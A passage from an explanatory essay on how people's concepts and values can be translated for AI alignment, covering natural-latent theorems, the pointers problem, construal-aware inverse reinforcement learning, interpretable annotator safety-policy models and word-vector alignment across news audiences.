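$$P[X_1=x_1,X_2=x_2\mid\Lambda=\lambda]=P[X_1=x_1\mid\Lambda=\lambda]\;P[X_2=x_2\mid\Lambda=\lambda]$$

In other words, the latent explains everything that connects them. The two transcripts are connected because they show the same policy. Each combination of policy and language has a probability of 1/4 in a single transcript. If the transcripts were independent, an English transcript presenting all sides followed by a French one doing the same would have a probability of 1/16, but the actual probability is 1/8. Once Alice knows that the policy is to present all sides, each language has a probability of 1/2 and the pair has a probability of 1/4, which is the product of the two, so $W$ mediates.

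A latent is redundant if either observable alone is enough to determine it:

$$\Lambda=f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$$

for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$. $W$ is redundant too, because anyone can read the policy off either transcript. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent that both mediates and is redundant a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas that has settled into equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and once someone knows it, the detailed state of one chunk reveals nothing about another chunk far away.

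Suppose Alice's latent is $W$, while Bob's is $(W,a)$, because he thinks of the policy and the language of the first transcript together. His latent also mediates, because it completely determines the first transcript, and the second can add no information about it. But nobody can recover Bob's latent from the second transcript, which contains no information about $a$.

| Latent | Mediates | Readable from $X_1$ | Readable from $X_2$ |
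|---|---|---|---|
| $W$ | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| $(W,a)$ | Yes | Yes | No |
| $(W,b)$ | Yes | No | Yes |
| A constant | No | Yes | Yes |

Bob can translate his latent into Alice's by ignoring the language. Alice cannot translate hers into Bob's, because both languages are equally likely given $W$.

### The two theorems

The first theorem applies to any pair of latents, whoever uses them. If $\Lambda$ mediates between the observables and $\Lambda'$ is redundant over them, then $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

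To prove the exact case, we fix the value of $\Lambda$. Because $\Lambda$ mediates, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But both $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ always equal $\Lambda'$, so they always equal each other. Two independent quantities can only be certain to match if neither varies. Two independent fair coin tosses, for instance, differ half the time. So each value of $\Lambda$ goes with a single value of $\Lambda'$, which means $\Lambda$ determines $\Lambda'$.

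A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, meaning that every other mediator contains all its information. It is also the largest redundant latent, because it determines every other redundant latent. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents over the same observables, each person's latent determines the other's, so they can translate in both directions.

The second theorem assumes that Alice's latent mediates and that Bob may use any latent that mediates. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of his if and only if hers is natural.

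The "if" half follows from the first theorem. For the "only if" half, Wentworth and Lorell use the fact that Bob can choose $X_1$ itself as his latent. $X_1$ always mediates, because once it is fixed it cannot vary with anything. Bob can also choose $X_2$ for the same reason. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of $X_1$ and also a function of $X_2$, which is the definition of redundancy. In the example, Bob's latent $(W,a)$ is the first transcript. If Alice had chosen $(W,a)$ and Bob $(W,b)$, he could not have worked out her latent, so Alice's latent is guaranteed to translate only if it is limited to what both transcripts show.

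In the comments on the online version of *Natural Latents*, a reader explains why the theorem must assume that Alice's latent mediates. Without that assumption, her latent could be a constant, which anyone can compute but which describes nothing.

The conditions are easier to meet if Alice's concept only has to be translated into Bob's, and not the reverse. For Bob's latents to determine her concept, his must mediate but hers need only be redundant, so her concept doesn't have to explain any of the evidence. A voter's concept of an assistant that "presents all sides" could qualify even if the voter doesn't know why the assistant behaves that way.

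### Noisy evidence

Real evidence is rarely as clean as the transcripts. Suppose two neighbouring towns each record whether it rained each day. Each town has rain on half of all days, and the records match on 90 per cent of days. A day's two records have no exact natural latent. A redundant latent must be recoverable from each record alone. Since all four combinations of wet and dry occur, its value when the first town is wet must equal its value when the second is wet and its value when the second is dry. The same is true when the first town is dry, so the latent is constant. The two records are not independent, so a constant cannot mediate between them.

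Wentworth and Lorell therefore allow for errors, which they measure in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about the latent that remains after someone sees only one of the observables. The mediation error is the amount of information the observables still share once someone knows the latent. In the rain example, a constant latent has no redundancy error, but it has a mediation error of 0.531 bits because it explains none of the connection between the two towns' records. Using the first town's record as the latent removes the mediation error, but leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about that record for someone who sees only the second town's.

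The first theorem survives such errors, because they simply add up:

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le\epsilon_{\text{med}}+\epsilon_1+\epsilon_2$$

Here $H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)$ is the average uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ for someone who knows $\Lambda$, $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the mediation error of $\Lambda$, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are the redundancy errors of $\Lambda'$ for the two observables.

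In the paper's worked example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, that is, whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times and does the same. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches because the flips are independent once she knows it. The first batch's median is nearly redundant, since she can compute it from the first batch without error and from the second with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. In its simplest form, which counts the larger redundancy error twice, the theorem implies that the bias determines this median to within about 0.12 bits. Tracking the two errors separately lowers the bound to 0.058 bits. A rough direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, which is below both bounds.

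The two medians match about 98 per cent of the time, and the remaining uncertainty averages only 0.058 bits, but the errors are concentrated in cases where the coin's bias is very close to one half. In those cases, the second batch leaves Carol with nearly a full bit of uncertainty, so she might as well guess. When the coin is clearly biased, the batch leaves her almost none. A translation between two people's concepts could likewise be almost perfect on average and useless for borderline cases, which is where psychologists found that people's use of common words differs.

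The coin's exact bias is harder to share than which side comes up more often. Two 2026 posts on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this research appears, connect the problem to older results in information theory. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* considers a pair of bits like the rain records. The simplest latent that fully explains their connection is a hidden bit that each record copies with an error rate of about 5 per cent. That latent contains 0.873 bits of information about the records, more than the 0.531 bits the records share.

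*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* derives a rule for the excess. Call $r_1$ the amount that $X_2$ still reveals about the latent to someone who already knows $X_1$, and $r_2$ the reverse. Then

$$r_1+r_2=\big[I(\Lambda;X_1,X_2)-I(X_1;X_2)\big]+I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The last term is the mediation error. For the hidden bit behind the rain it is zero, so the two remainders add up to 0.873 − 0.531, or 0.342 bits, and by symmetry each is 0.171. These remainders are a more lenient measure than Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy error, because they ignore anything about the latent that neither observable reveals.

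For two equally long runs of rolls of a biased die, the remainder for the exact bias is about half a bit, and more rolls don't reduce it. The second run always doubles the evidence, which halves the variance of the estimate and so adds half a bit of information about the bias. The remainder measures this added information, not the estimate's error, so it persists even as more rolls make the estimate as precise as anyone could need.

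Coarse categories therefore translate more reliably than fine ones. A reader of *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural* gives the example of a mirror that fogs over and skin that comes out in goose pimples, depending on the temperature. If both happen at the same temperatures, you can tell from either one whether the room is above or below the threshold, but not what the temperature is. The post tries to prove that a coarse latent like this, which each observable nearly determines, exists whenever a noisier one does. The first proof, from 2025, contained a step that its authors could not repair, and they announced a new proof a year later.

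### When people predict different things

The theorems tolerate error in mediation and redundancy, but they tolerate much less difference between Alice's and Bob's predictions. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a 2024 post from the same research programme, gives a counterexample. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are each a million random bits. One agent is almost certain $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, and the other is almost certain the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, or about one in a quadrillion.

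The two agents' predictions differ by only about 50 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure, which seems small for strings of a million bits. But the first agent's natural latent is the entire string, because that agent is almost certain that both observables contain it. The second agent's latent is empty, because that agent is almost certain that there is nothing to explain. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but they differ by a million bits of content, so the first agent's concept cannot be derived from the second agent's latent.

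Intuitively, the two agents' predictions are very different, since 50 bits is as surprising as 50 heads in a row. The post acknowledges this and suggests that the divergence may be the wrong measure of closeness. It also considers adding a condition that would exclude fragile latents, or assuming one true distribution that both agents are trying to learn. A later addition limits how far latents built in a particular way can differ, but this limit loosens as the number of variables grows.

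Some readers doubted that the theory needed repair. One pointed out that a single clever experiment can lead neuroscientists to divide up the brain in new ways, so a small update should sometimes change the latents completely. Another thought that realistic agents would keep both theories in mind, each with its own concepts, until the evidence favoured one. In the discussion under *Natural Latents*, an author confirmed that the theorems can still fail when predictions agree only approximately, but said that another version of the theory avoids the problem.

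People with different worldviews can resemble the agents in the counterexample. Someone who believes that dreams foretell events has a concept of an omen, which connects dreams to what happens afterwards. Someone who thinks dreams and later events are unrelated doesn't need that concept, because they see no connection to explain. Even if the two agree about nearly everything else and each gives the other's view some tiny probability, "omen" may not be translatable into the second person's concepts.

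Translation is easier for Grace and Hugo because they agree about much that bears on the hill. Let $X_1$ be how the townspeople treat it in spring and $X_2$ how they treat it in autumn, including whether they lower their voices, leave flowers and object to building. If Grace and Hugo predict this behaviour equally well, and either season is enough to tell whether the townspeople revere the hill, then Hugo's concept is redundant. Whatever Grace uses to explain why the two seasons are alike must then determine his concept, so she can work out what he would call sacred even if she thinks he misuses the word.

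The reverse translation has no such guarantee. Nobody can tell from the townspeople's behaviour whether God has set the hill apart, because they might revere a hill that God has not chosen. If Grace expects signs, such as answered prayers, her predictions differ from Hugo's and the theorem doesn't apply to that evidence. If she expects nothing that he doesn't, her concept makes no difference to any observation they could compare. Hugo can still treat Grace's statements as evidence about her, and so learn which places she calls sacred and perhaps predict which others she would, but this tells him only about Grace.

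The guarantee also assumes that both people divide the evidence in the same way. Suppose someone sorts the transcripts by topic, so that $X_1$ is the policy in both and $X_2$ is the language of both. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so a constant both mediates and is redundant. $W$ is no longer natural because the languages don't reveal the policy, so the guarantee no longer applies to it, even though the world and the predictions are the same as before. Esme and Farid could have this problem if she compares the shares within each job while he compares what people earn over a year.

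Mediation is also a hard condition for people to meet, because the translator's latents must explain everything that connects the observables. A single word almost never does. Two speeches by the same politician resemble each other because of the politician's honesty, but also because of party, accent and speechwriter. The theorem more plausibly applies when $\Lambda^B$ stands for everything Bob believes about the matter, but then the translation may draw on all those beliefs. Bob may be able to work out what Alice means without having a word for it or a quick way to work it out. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that people would still have to find out which words refer to natural latents, and over which parts of the world.

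### From shared descriptions to shared values

People can translate each other's concepts perfectly and still want different things. If all 100 voters in the invented ballot on "truthful" read the transcripts, identified the assistant's policy and learned what every other voter means by the word, they would remain split over which policy they want. Translation would expose the false agreement, but the developer would still need an aggregation rule to choose between the policies.

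Translation does matter for values in another way, because people's values depend on their latents. In the 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a genocide in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, the person ranks that world as highly as an otherwise identical one without the genocide. If a few pictures show mass graves in news broadcasts, the system may learn only that the person dislikes seeing such things on the news, even though the person wants the killing not to happen, whether or not anyone reports it.

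Wentworth's model of a person chooses the action $A$ with the highest expected utility,

$$\max_A\;E\big[u(\Lambda)\mid A\big]$$

where the utility $u$ depends on latents such as other people's happiness, not on sense data such as the sight of a smile. The expectation is only the person's estimate. What the person cares about is the actual value of $\Lambda$, which they may never learn. Someone can hope that a friend who disappeared ten years ago is living happily and never find out. Nor can their choices show how much they value the happiness of strangers whom those choices never affect.

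The pointers problem is to work out what, if anything, a person's latents correspond to in the world or in another model, and what "correspond" should mean. Wentworth's hardest example is someone who values the happiness of ghosts. If there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model corresponds to that value. An AI system that adopts the person's model will predict badly, but if it keeps its own, that model may contain nothing the value applies to. Asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the difficulty, because people cannot foresee all of an action's effects, and some actions may not fit their concepts. Wentworth doubts, for example, that genetic engineering would have fitted a premodern thinker's world model.

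The problem multiplies when a system aggregates many people's values. Harsanyi's weighted sum applies every person's utility function to the same outcome $x$. If each person's utility depends on that person's own latents, the sum needs a translation $\tau_i$ for each of them:

$$U(x)=\sum_i w_i\,U_i\big(\tau_i(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the outcome as the system describes it, and $\tau_i(x)$ is the same outcome in person $i$'s terms. The first theorem guarantees that $\tau_i$ exists if the system and the person predict the same observables, the system's description mediates between those observables, and the person's latents are redundant over them. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents natural latents as a tool for bridging the gap between the internals of an AI system's model and those of a human's.

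Hugo's concern for the hill could meet these conditions, but Grace's cannot. If a developer substitutes "revered" for her "set apart by God", every term in the sum will have a value, but one will measure something Grace didn't ask for. Leaving her term out would treat her as indifferent to the hill. Whether she would accept a substitute depends on her values and can't be derived from the theorems. People face a similar choice in an ontological crisis, when they discover that something they valued doesn't exist as they had conceived it.

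Another reader of *Natural Latents* doubts that the conditions hold for much of what people value, because typical sensors don't come close to determining it. Contentment and resignation may look alike in every recording of someone's face. Interviews add evidence, but a person who has hidden unhappiness for years may hide it from an interviewer too.

### How many concepts are natural

Wentworth proposes that most human concepts meet the theorems' conditions. If hardly any did, the theorems would be of little use. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts summarise the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same concepts. "Tree" is a good candidate because examining one tree reveals a lot about others. In *The Pointers Problem*, he argues that even an alien with a radically different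 model of the world could recognise the pattern.

Wentworth and Lorell expect minds to converge on natural latents for two reasons, though they don't prove that this will happen. A mind with limited capacity that has to predict one thing from another should tend to keep the smallest summary that explains the connection. A mind that cannot rely on any single observation should tend to track what many observations show. A natural latent is both the smallest such summary and something that many observations show.

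They also cite evidence from babies and neural networks. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible unless they had already narrowed down what a word might refer to. Neural networks contain structures that people can interpret, and researchers have had some success in merging networks, which suggests that the networks had learned similar internal representations. This evidence is more relevant to concepts of objects than to concepts of values. A child who quickly learns what "dog" means may still argue for years about what "fair" means. Developers also train most networks on text and photographs that people produced, so a network's concepts may resemble ours because it learned from us. That resemblance is therefore weak evidence that people in different cultures would arrive at similar concepts independently.

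The psychological and linguistic evidence on differences in meaning measures whether people's concepts are the same, not whether they can be translated, so it doesn't refute the hypothesis. Two people who compare penguins in different ways may still be able to predict each other's answers. But words align unevenly across languages, which suggests that the hypothesis holds better for some concepts than for others.

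*Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of Wentworth's earlier work, separates the claim that many minds use similar abstractions from the claim that a particular kind of redundant information describes those abstractions mathematically. Evidence for the first claim would not establish the second. The review gives formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results, but it also criticises his research programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment. Wentworth largely agreed that several key claims lacked theoretical support. He conceded that he had relied on intuitions from physics and assumed too quickly that a few numbers can summarise the constraints linking distant parts of a system.

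*Abstractions are not Natural* challenges the hypothesis itself, arguing, much like an earlier post, that abstractions depend on the observer. The second theorem does not rule out this objection, since regrouping the two transcripts made a natural latent disappear. A defender can answer that people have similar senses and live among similar objects, so they will usually divide the evidence in similar ways. That answer is reasonable for trees but weaker for fairness, where people disagree about which facts belong together.

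Nobody has yet turned the theory into a tool for consultations. When a reader asked about applications to AI safety, one of its authors replied that anyone trying to apply it directly to large language models was "probably very deeply confused" about abstraction and language. A developer could still check one of the theory's conditions without the mathematics. They could split each assistant's transcripts into two random halves and ask each participant to judge, from each half separately, whether the assistant is respectful. If someone's two verdicts nearly always match across many assistants, that person's concept of respect is close to redundant over the halves. It would be much harder to check that another person or a model has latents that explain everything the two halves have in common.

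## Inferring concepts from choices, labels and word use

People are poor at defining the words they use, and interviewing thousands of participants is expensive. Some researchers therefore try to infer people's concepts from the options they choose, the labels they give to texts, and the contexts in which they use words.

### Values and construals

Inverse reinforcement learning is a way to infer what someone wants from what they do. An observer considers the goals a person might have and favours those that best explain their actions. The standard version assumes that the person understands the situation as the observer does. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) drops that assumption.

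In their example, a woman walks through a city to buy coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a courtyard she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows it is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

Rane and colleagues would have the observer infer two things at once, namely what the person values and how the person construes the task:

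$$P(R,\tilde T\mid\zeta)\;\propto\;P(R,\tilde T)\,\prod_t \pi_{(R,\tilde T)}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\propto$ means "is proportional to", $\zeta$ is the record of the person's actions, and $R$ is the reward function, which gives how much the person values each result. $\tilde T$ is the construal, the person's simplified picture of what each action leads to. $\pi_{(R,\tilde T)}(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that a person with values $R$ and construal $\tilde T$ would take action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The observer scores each combination of values and construal by how well it predicts the recorded actions, and weights that score by how plausible the combination was before the actions were seen.

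The researchers tested this in three small mazes, each with a pink goal and a yellow goal. Some of the blocks had notches that a walker could pass through. One simulated walker preferred pink but treated every block as solid, so it went to the pink goal in only one maze and to the yellow goal in the other two. A model that inferred only values assigned high probability to this walker preferring yellow, while the joint model correctly inferred a preference for pink.

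Next, 100 people watched the same routes and answered the same questions. In the hard case, 70 per cent identified the walker's preference correctly, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three cases. Their answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with the simpler model's, though each figure comes from only four data points. The instructions told participants that a walker might overlook the notches and would always go to the preferred goal if it seemed accessible, so they knew in advance which construals to consider and how preferences led to actions.

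Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much a system that ignores construals can lose on the real task:

$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot\max_{s,a}\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1$$

$\gamma$ is the discount rate, which sets how much weight later rewards get, and $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty in one step. The last factor is the largest gap between what an action really leads to, $T$, and what the person thinks it leads to. It ranges from 0 to 2, and wrongly believing that a door is locked gives the full 2. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the formula gives a limit of 180 on the loss from that mistake. But total discounted rewards then always lie between −10 and 10, so the loss cannot exceed 20. The formula is therefore informative only for small misunderstandings, and the mazes are better evidence that a construal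 like the woman's can mislead an observer.

### Several explanations for one choice

The woman's mistake about the door comes from a different belief, not a different concept. The same is true of the paper's other examples, such as people who don't apply for financial support because they don't know they are eligible. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky et al., 2024) describes a case that is more clearly about concepts. Young children who watch someone pour equal amounts of liquid into a tall glass and a short, wide one will say the tall glass contains more, because they lack the adult concept of volume. A child who wants to share juice fairly might therefore fill both glasses to the same height. An observer who assumed the child had the adult concept would think the child was favouring whoever got the wide glass.

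The calculation works the same way if we replace the construal with a concept. Ben, for example, picked the fasting plan over the refusal. He may have a wide concept of harm, which includes risks that people choose to run, or a narrow one, which excludes them. He may also put either avoiding harm or the user's wishes first. We assume that all four combinations are equally likely before we see his choice, and that people pick the response they favour 88 per cent of the time.

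| Ben's concept of harm | What he puts first | Chance that he picks the plan | Probability after he picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | Avoiding harm | 12% | 4% |
| Wide | The user's wishes | 88% | 32% |
| Narrow | Avoiding harm | 88% | 32% |
| Narrow | The user's wishes | 88% | 32% |

His choice nearly rules out the first combination but doesn't distinguish between the other three. The probability that he puts the user's wishes first is now 64 per cent. An observer who assumed that everyone has the wide concept would put it at 88 per cent. If Ben makes the same choice in three similar cases, that observer will be more than 99 per cent sure, while the probability from the joint calculation never goes above two-thirds. More data of the same kind therefore makes an observer who ignores differences in concepts more confident without any new reason to be.

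It would help to ask Ben about a different case, in which a user wants to impose the fast on a confused elderly parent. This counts as harm under either concept. If Ben prefers a refusal this time, the probability that he has a narrow concept of harm and puts avoiding harm first rises to 71 per cent. If he again prefers the plan, he probably puts the user's wishes first, in which case we can't infer his concept of harm from his choices because it doesn't affect them.

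### Why choices alone are not enough

The example allowed only four explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show what happens without such limits. They explain a person's behaviour by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. They also suppose that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. The observer has to find a pair that satisfies

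$$p(R)=\dot\pi$$

where $\dot\pi$ is the known behaviour. Every possible reward function passes this test, because for each one there is a planner that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no values at all.

Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair, and they find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

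- The person wants nothing and would behave this way regardless.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Even a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour has an alternative that is about as simple, in which the person has the opposite values but plans so badly that they behave the same way, so favouring simpler explanations cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposite.

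The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, in which operations like reversing a sign take little code. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, and their arguments for this are mostly informal. One is that a sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

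They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observation cannot supply these normative assumptions. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about what others want.

Unrestricted concepts cause the same problem. Someone could claim that Ben cares only about avoiding harm and that by "harmful" he means whatever he turns down, or that he seeks out harm and by "harmful" means whatever he picks. Both claims fit every choice he will ever make.

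Rane and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only two construals and assuming that walkers plan almost optimally given what they notice. These assumptions are harmless in a maze, but to apply the method to "fair", someone would have to list the concepts that people might have, and the method could never find one missing from the list. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. If a developer pools choices from both countries, they may interpret everyone's choices using assumptions that reflect one country's way of explaining behaviour.

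### A rulebook for each annotator

Annotators often label hundreds or thousands of texts, which is enough to look for patterns in one person's judgements. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, do this with Annotator Policy Models. Each is a simple model that predicts which texts one annotator will label unsafe from the concepts present in the text. They built the first set in four steps:

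1. OpenAI's GPT-4o read texts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, and listed the words and phrases relevant to safety.
2. The researchers removed near-duplicates and grouped the rest, and GPT-4o named each group. "Bullets" and "gunpowder", for example, became "ammunition". The result was a vocabulary of 483 concepts.
3. A Google model measured how close each text was to each concept. The researchers counted the closest ones as present, about ten per text on average.
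4. For each annotator, they fitted a model that predicts the annotator's labels from the concepts present.

They tried two types of model. One is logistic regression with no negative weights:

$$P(\text{unsafe}\mid x)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_j w_j\,g_j(x)\Big),\qquad w_j\ge 0$$

Here $g_j(x)$ is 1 if concept $j$ is present in text $x$ and 0 otherwise, $w_j$ is its weight for this annotator, and $b$ is a constant. The other type is a list of rules, any one of which is enough to make a text unsafe. When GPT-4o itself annotated the drugs and weapons texts in BeaverTails, its fitted rules included "weaponry" alone and "substances" together with "harm". In both types, a text is safe by default, and the presence of a concept can only move the judgment toward unsafe.

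The abstract gives the models' accuracy as over 80 per cent, but the results in the paper range from 71 to 91 per cent. The two highest, 90 and 91, are for the human labels that came with BeaverTails. Five AI models also served as annotators on two datasets. The 20 accuracy figures for them average about 78 per cent, and only 5 are above 80. Accuracy also doesn't show how many unsafe texts were missed. The rules fitted to the labels of one small model, Qwen3-4B, predicted 73 per cent of its BeaverTails labels correctly but identified only 47 per cent of the texts it had labelled unsafe.

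To test whether the method could find a known difference, the researchers created two artificial annotators, Alice and Bob (unrelated to the reasoners in the theorems on natural latents). They used GPT-4o for both, instructing Alice to treat weapons as safe and Bob to treat drugs as safe. The concepts that only Alice's model used all concerned drugs, and those that only Bob's model used all concerned weapons.

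This test was easy because weapons and drugs are separate topics and the vocabulary covers both. Two people who both object to weapons but disagree about whether a hunting knife is one would be harder to tell apart.

In another test, GPT-4o edited unsafe texts to remove the concepts behind a model's prediction. After most edits, the annotator's new label matched the model's new prediction, which suggests that the concepts had influenced the label and were not just correlated with it. But some edits only added a note that the text was fictional, so if the annotator then changed its label, it may have been responding to the note.

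### Misread tasks, vague policies and different values

Oesterling and colleagues want to know why annotators disagree, because the remedy depends on the reason. Annotators who misunderstand the task need better training. If the safety policy is ambiguous, its writers should clarify it. If annotators have different values, the developer has to deliberate about how to accommodate them.

The researchers applied the method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations with a chatbot, 43,050 ratings in all. The users in these conversations were trying to provoke the chatbot, and raters had to judge only its replies. The vocabulary of 483 concepts did not cover this, so the researchers drew up another list that included descriptions such as "model: asks a follow-up question". They fitted rules to each rater's labels and to a set of reference labels from safety experts,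 then looked for rules that a rater's model contained and the experts' did not. Three patterns stood out:

- Some raters called a conversation unsafe because of what the user said, even when the reply was safe. The researchers count this as misreading the task.
- Some considered a reply unsafe if the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The researchers attribute this to the policy, which doesn't say whether changing the subject is enough.
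- Some objected to follow-up questions about harmful topics. The policy is unclear about these too.

To look for differences in values, the researchers fitted rules to the majority label within each demographic group. One rule, which appeared for Millennials but not for older raters, combined false claims presented as true, a kind reply and a change of subject. It applied to a conversation in which the user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot made some encouraging remarks about nature, then asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Another rule set college-educated raters apart from those with a high-school education or less. It applied to a conversation in which the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which the college-educated raters considered unsafe.

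The models show which annotators disagree about what, but not why, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers look for the explanation themselves by comparing the disagreement with the task instructions, asking whether the policy covers the case, and checking whether the difference follows demographic lines. None of these checks is conclusive. For example, college-educated raters may care more about bad medical advice, or they may have a different concept of medical advice and count a home remedy as an instance when others don't. People within one group can also have different values.

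They also say the boundary between a vague policy and different values is blurry, because clarifying a policy often requires choosing between values. One of their examples is a rule that a chatbot should "encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". Any clarification would adopt some people's understanding of those words over other people's. Similarly, a developer could clarify the rule about changing the subject by declaring that changing the subject is enough, but a rater who believes that letting a slur pass condones it would then be applying a rule they reject.

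Researchers could separate these explanations by revising the instructions and having the same people rate the conversations again. If the new instructions are clear, people who had misread the task should change their labels, and those who had only interpreted the policy differently should converge. People with different values might also follow the clearer policy even if they disagree with it, so the researchers would have to ask people what the policy should be. Oesterling and colleagues leave the effect of revised policies to future work.

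Another possible explanation is chance, since some rules will fit by accident with only 350 labels per rater and many possible combinations of concepts. The researchers refitted the weighted models for demographic groups 1,000 times on random subsets of the data, and most weights were stable. They did not do this for the rule lists or for individual raters.

### Whose vocabulary the models use

Every annotator's model uses the same list of concepts. Oesterling and colleagues intend the list to record what a text contains, not how to interpret it, so that any difference between two models comes from the annotators. But the 483 concepts include "offensive content", "manipulation", "deception" and "harm", which people tend to apply differently. One AI model produced the list, and another labels which texts contain each concept. The method therefore assumes that people share these concepts, although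 it is meant to study how their concepts differ.

Suppose the AI model marks 100 texts as offensive. Ana and Ben follow the same rule, that offensive texts are unsafe, but Ana considers 90 of the 100 offensive and Ben only 50. Their fitted log-odds of judging these texts unsafe would be 2.2 and 0, as if Ben cared less about offence, when the two actually have different concepts of what is offensive.

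The models also cannot represent exceptions. Ben's narrow concept of harm requires "chosen risk" to cancel "injury", but in these models no concept can make a text safer. The paper's example of a vague policy is a ban on "offensive language" that doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it. To model an annotator who would allow the quotation, the list would need a narrower concept, such as offensive language aimed at someone. The paper allows for such substitutes, and the DICES list, for instance, can contain both "model complies" and "model refuses".

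A rule can look strange when the list of concepts lacks the one it needs. On WildGuardMix, the second dataset, the rules fitted to GPT-4o and Qwen3-4B both treat any text marked "vaccination" as unsafe. Neither model probably classifies text as unsafe just because it mentions vaccines. The few texts on the subject may mostly have been misinformation, and "vaccination" may have been the closest match on the list.

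A defender can say that the shared list doesn't need to contain anyone's concepts, as long as its items are fine-grained enough to describe Ana's concept and Ben's equally well. Oesterling and colleagues accordingly advise choosing concepts so specific and factual that nobody would dispute them.

The defence fails where the list leaves out a concept that matters to a person. A list for the planning tool might include "place that people revere" but not "place that God has set apart", and Grace's labels would then look like inconsistent versions of Hugo's. Such a gap can be detected when a rater consistently gives different labels to two texts marked with the same concepts, because the rater is using a distinction that the list lacks. The researchers suggest letting annotators propose concepts as they work, which would help but would still require asking people what they mean.

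### Translating between news audiences

Another way to avoid a common list is to let each group's writing define its vocabulary. In *We Don't Speak the Same Language*, KhudaBukhsh, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) treated the audiences of American news channels as speakers of different languages, such as "CNN-English" and "Fox-News-English". They collected 86.6 million YouTube comments by 6.5 million users and assigned each user to the channel where they commented more.

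As in the comparison of languages by Thompson and colleagues, an algorithm gave each word a list of numbers, or vector, based on the contexts in which the audience used it. The two sets of vectors have no common orientation, much like two maps of one city without a compass. To line them up, the researchers used stopwords such as "the" and "of" as anchors, since these should mean the same to everyone. Finding the best rotation (or reflection) is a standard exercise called the orthogonal Procrustes problem:

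$$\min_{W^{\top}W=I}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_iW-y_i\rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the vectors of the $i$-th anchor word for the two audiences, and $W$ is the rotation. The condition $W^{\top}W=I$ keeps the distances between words the same. If $X$ and $Y$ are tables with the anchor vectors as rows, the solution is $W=UV^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the singular value decomposition $X^{\top}Y=U\Sigma V^{\top}$. To translate any other word, the algorithm rotates its vector and finds the nearest word in the other audience's vocabulary.

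Most words translate to themselves. For 2020, that was true of 90.2 per cent of the 5,000 most frequent words from CNN to Fox News, and 94.2 per cent from CNN to the more liberal MSNBC. The researchers were interested in the words that did not. In a random sample of 100 such pairs, 23 were near-synonyms and 3 were misspellings. Among the remaining types, some pairs name the same thing with different attitudes, as when "Pelosi" becomes "Pelousy". Others name different things:

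| Word among CNN viewers | Translation among Fox News viewers |
|---|---|
| democrats | republicans |
| solar | fossil |
| tapper (a CNN anchor) | hannity (a Fox News host) |
| kkk | blm |
| black lives matter | all lives matter |

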